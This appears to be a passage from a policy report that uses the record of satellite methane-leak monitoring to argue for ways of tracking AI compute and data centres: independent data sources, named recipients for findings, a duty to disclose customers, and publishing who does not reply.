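The clearest lesson from the methane record is to use more than one source of data. When MethaneSAT failed, nobody could repeat its regional measurements with the same instrument. UNEP's alert system avoids this weakness by drawing on many satellites. Several instruments also helped confirm that the leak at Hassi Messaoud had stopped. A compute tracker should likewise combine satellite images with permits, chip sales and customer records. These sources need to be independent of one another and hard to lose all at once. The EPA's proposal on public notice could remove many permits from view, and a commercial satellite company could stop selling images of sensitive sites.

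A monitor should also have a named recipient for its findings. The methane record suggests that this helps but doesn't prove it, because the governments that appointed focal points were probably more willing to cooperate anyway. The Algerian repair, which soon followed UNEP's meeting with the operator, is better evidence that reaching the right people helps. For AI compute, findings should go to an official who can act on them by demanding customer records, such as someone in an export control agency. Governments would also need instructions for what to do next. UNEP and the IEA published such instructions for methane in May 2026. Eco-Business' *Satellite methane alerts expanded to coal and waste sectors, UNEP announces* describes them as a guide to verifying emissions, mobilising operators and tracking repairs.

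The methane record also suggests, but does not establish, that a legal duty to answer notices would help. California's oil and gas operators answered almost every notice before any rule required it, probably because the sender could inspect them. The federal programme that would have tested a specific duty never started. The argument for such a duty is still stronger for AI than for methane, because most of what a monitor needs to know about a data centre, including who is using the chips and for what, would come from the operator's answer. A methane plume is evidence even if the operator ignores the notice. A narrow duty might require the owner of any site above a certain power to tell a regulator confidentially who its main customers are. Officials would need a way to check the answers, because a company with something to hide could lie.

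Publishing who hasn't answered is the least certain of these ideas. UNEP already posts whether it has received a reply, but nobody has tested whether this makes governments answer more often. The best evidence that publicity works comes from the Chinese factories, not from methane. A compute monitor could try it cheaply by listing the large sites whose owners declined to identify their users. The monitor should make clear that silence doesn't prove a violation, since a company may have ordinary commercial reasons not to name its customers. It should also count replies separately from changes in behaviour, because UNEP confused the two when it described unanswered alerts as leaks that nobody had dealt with.
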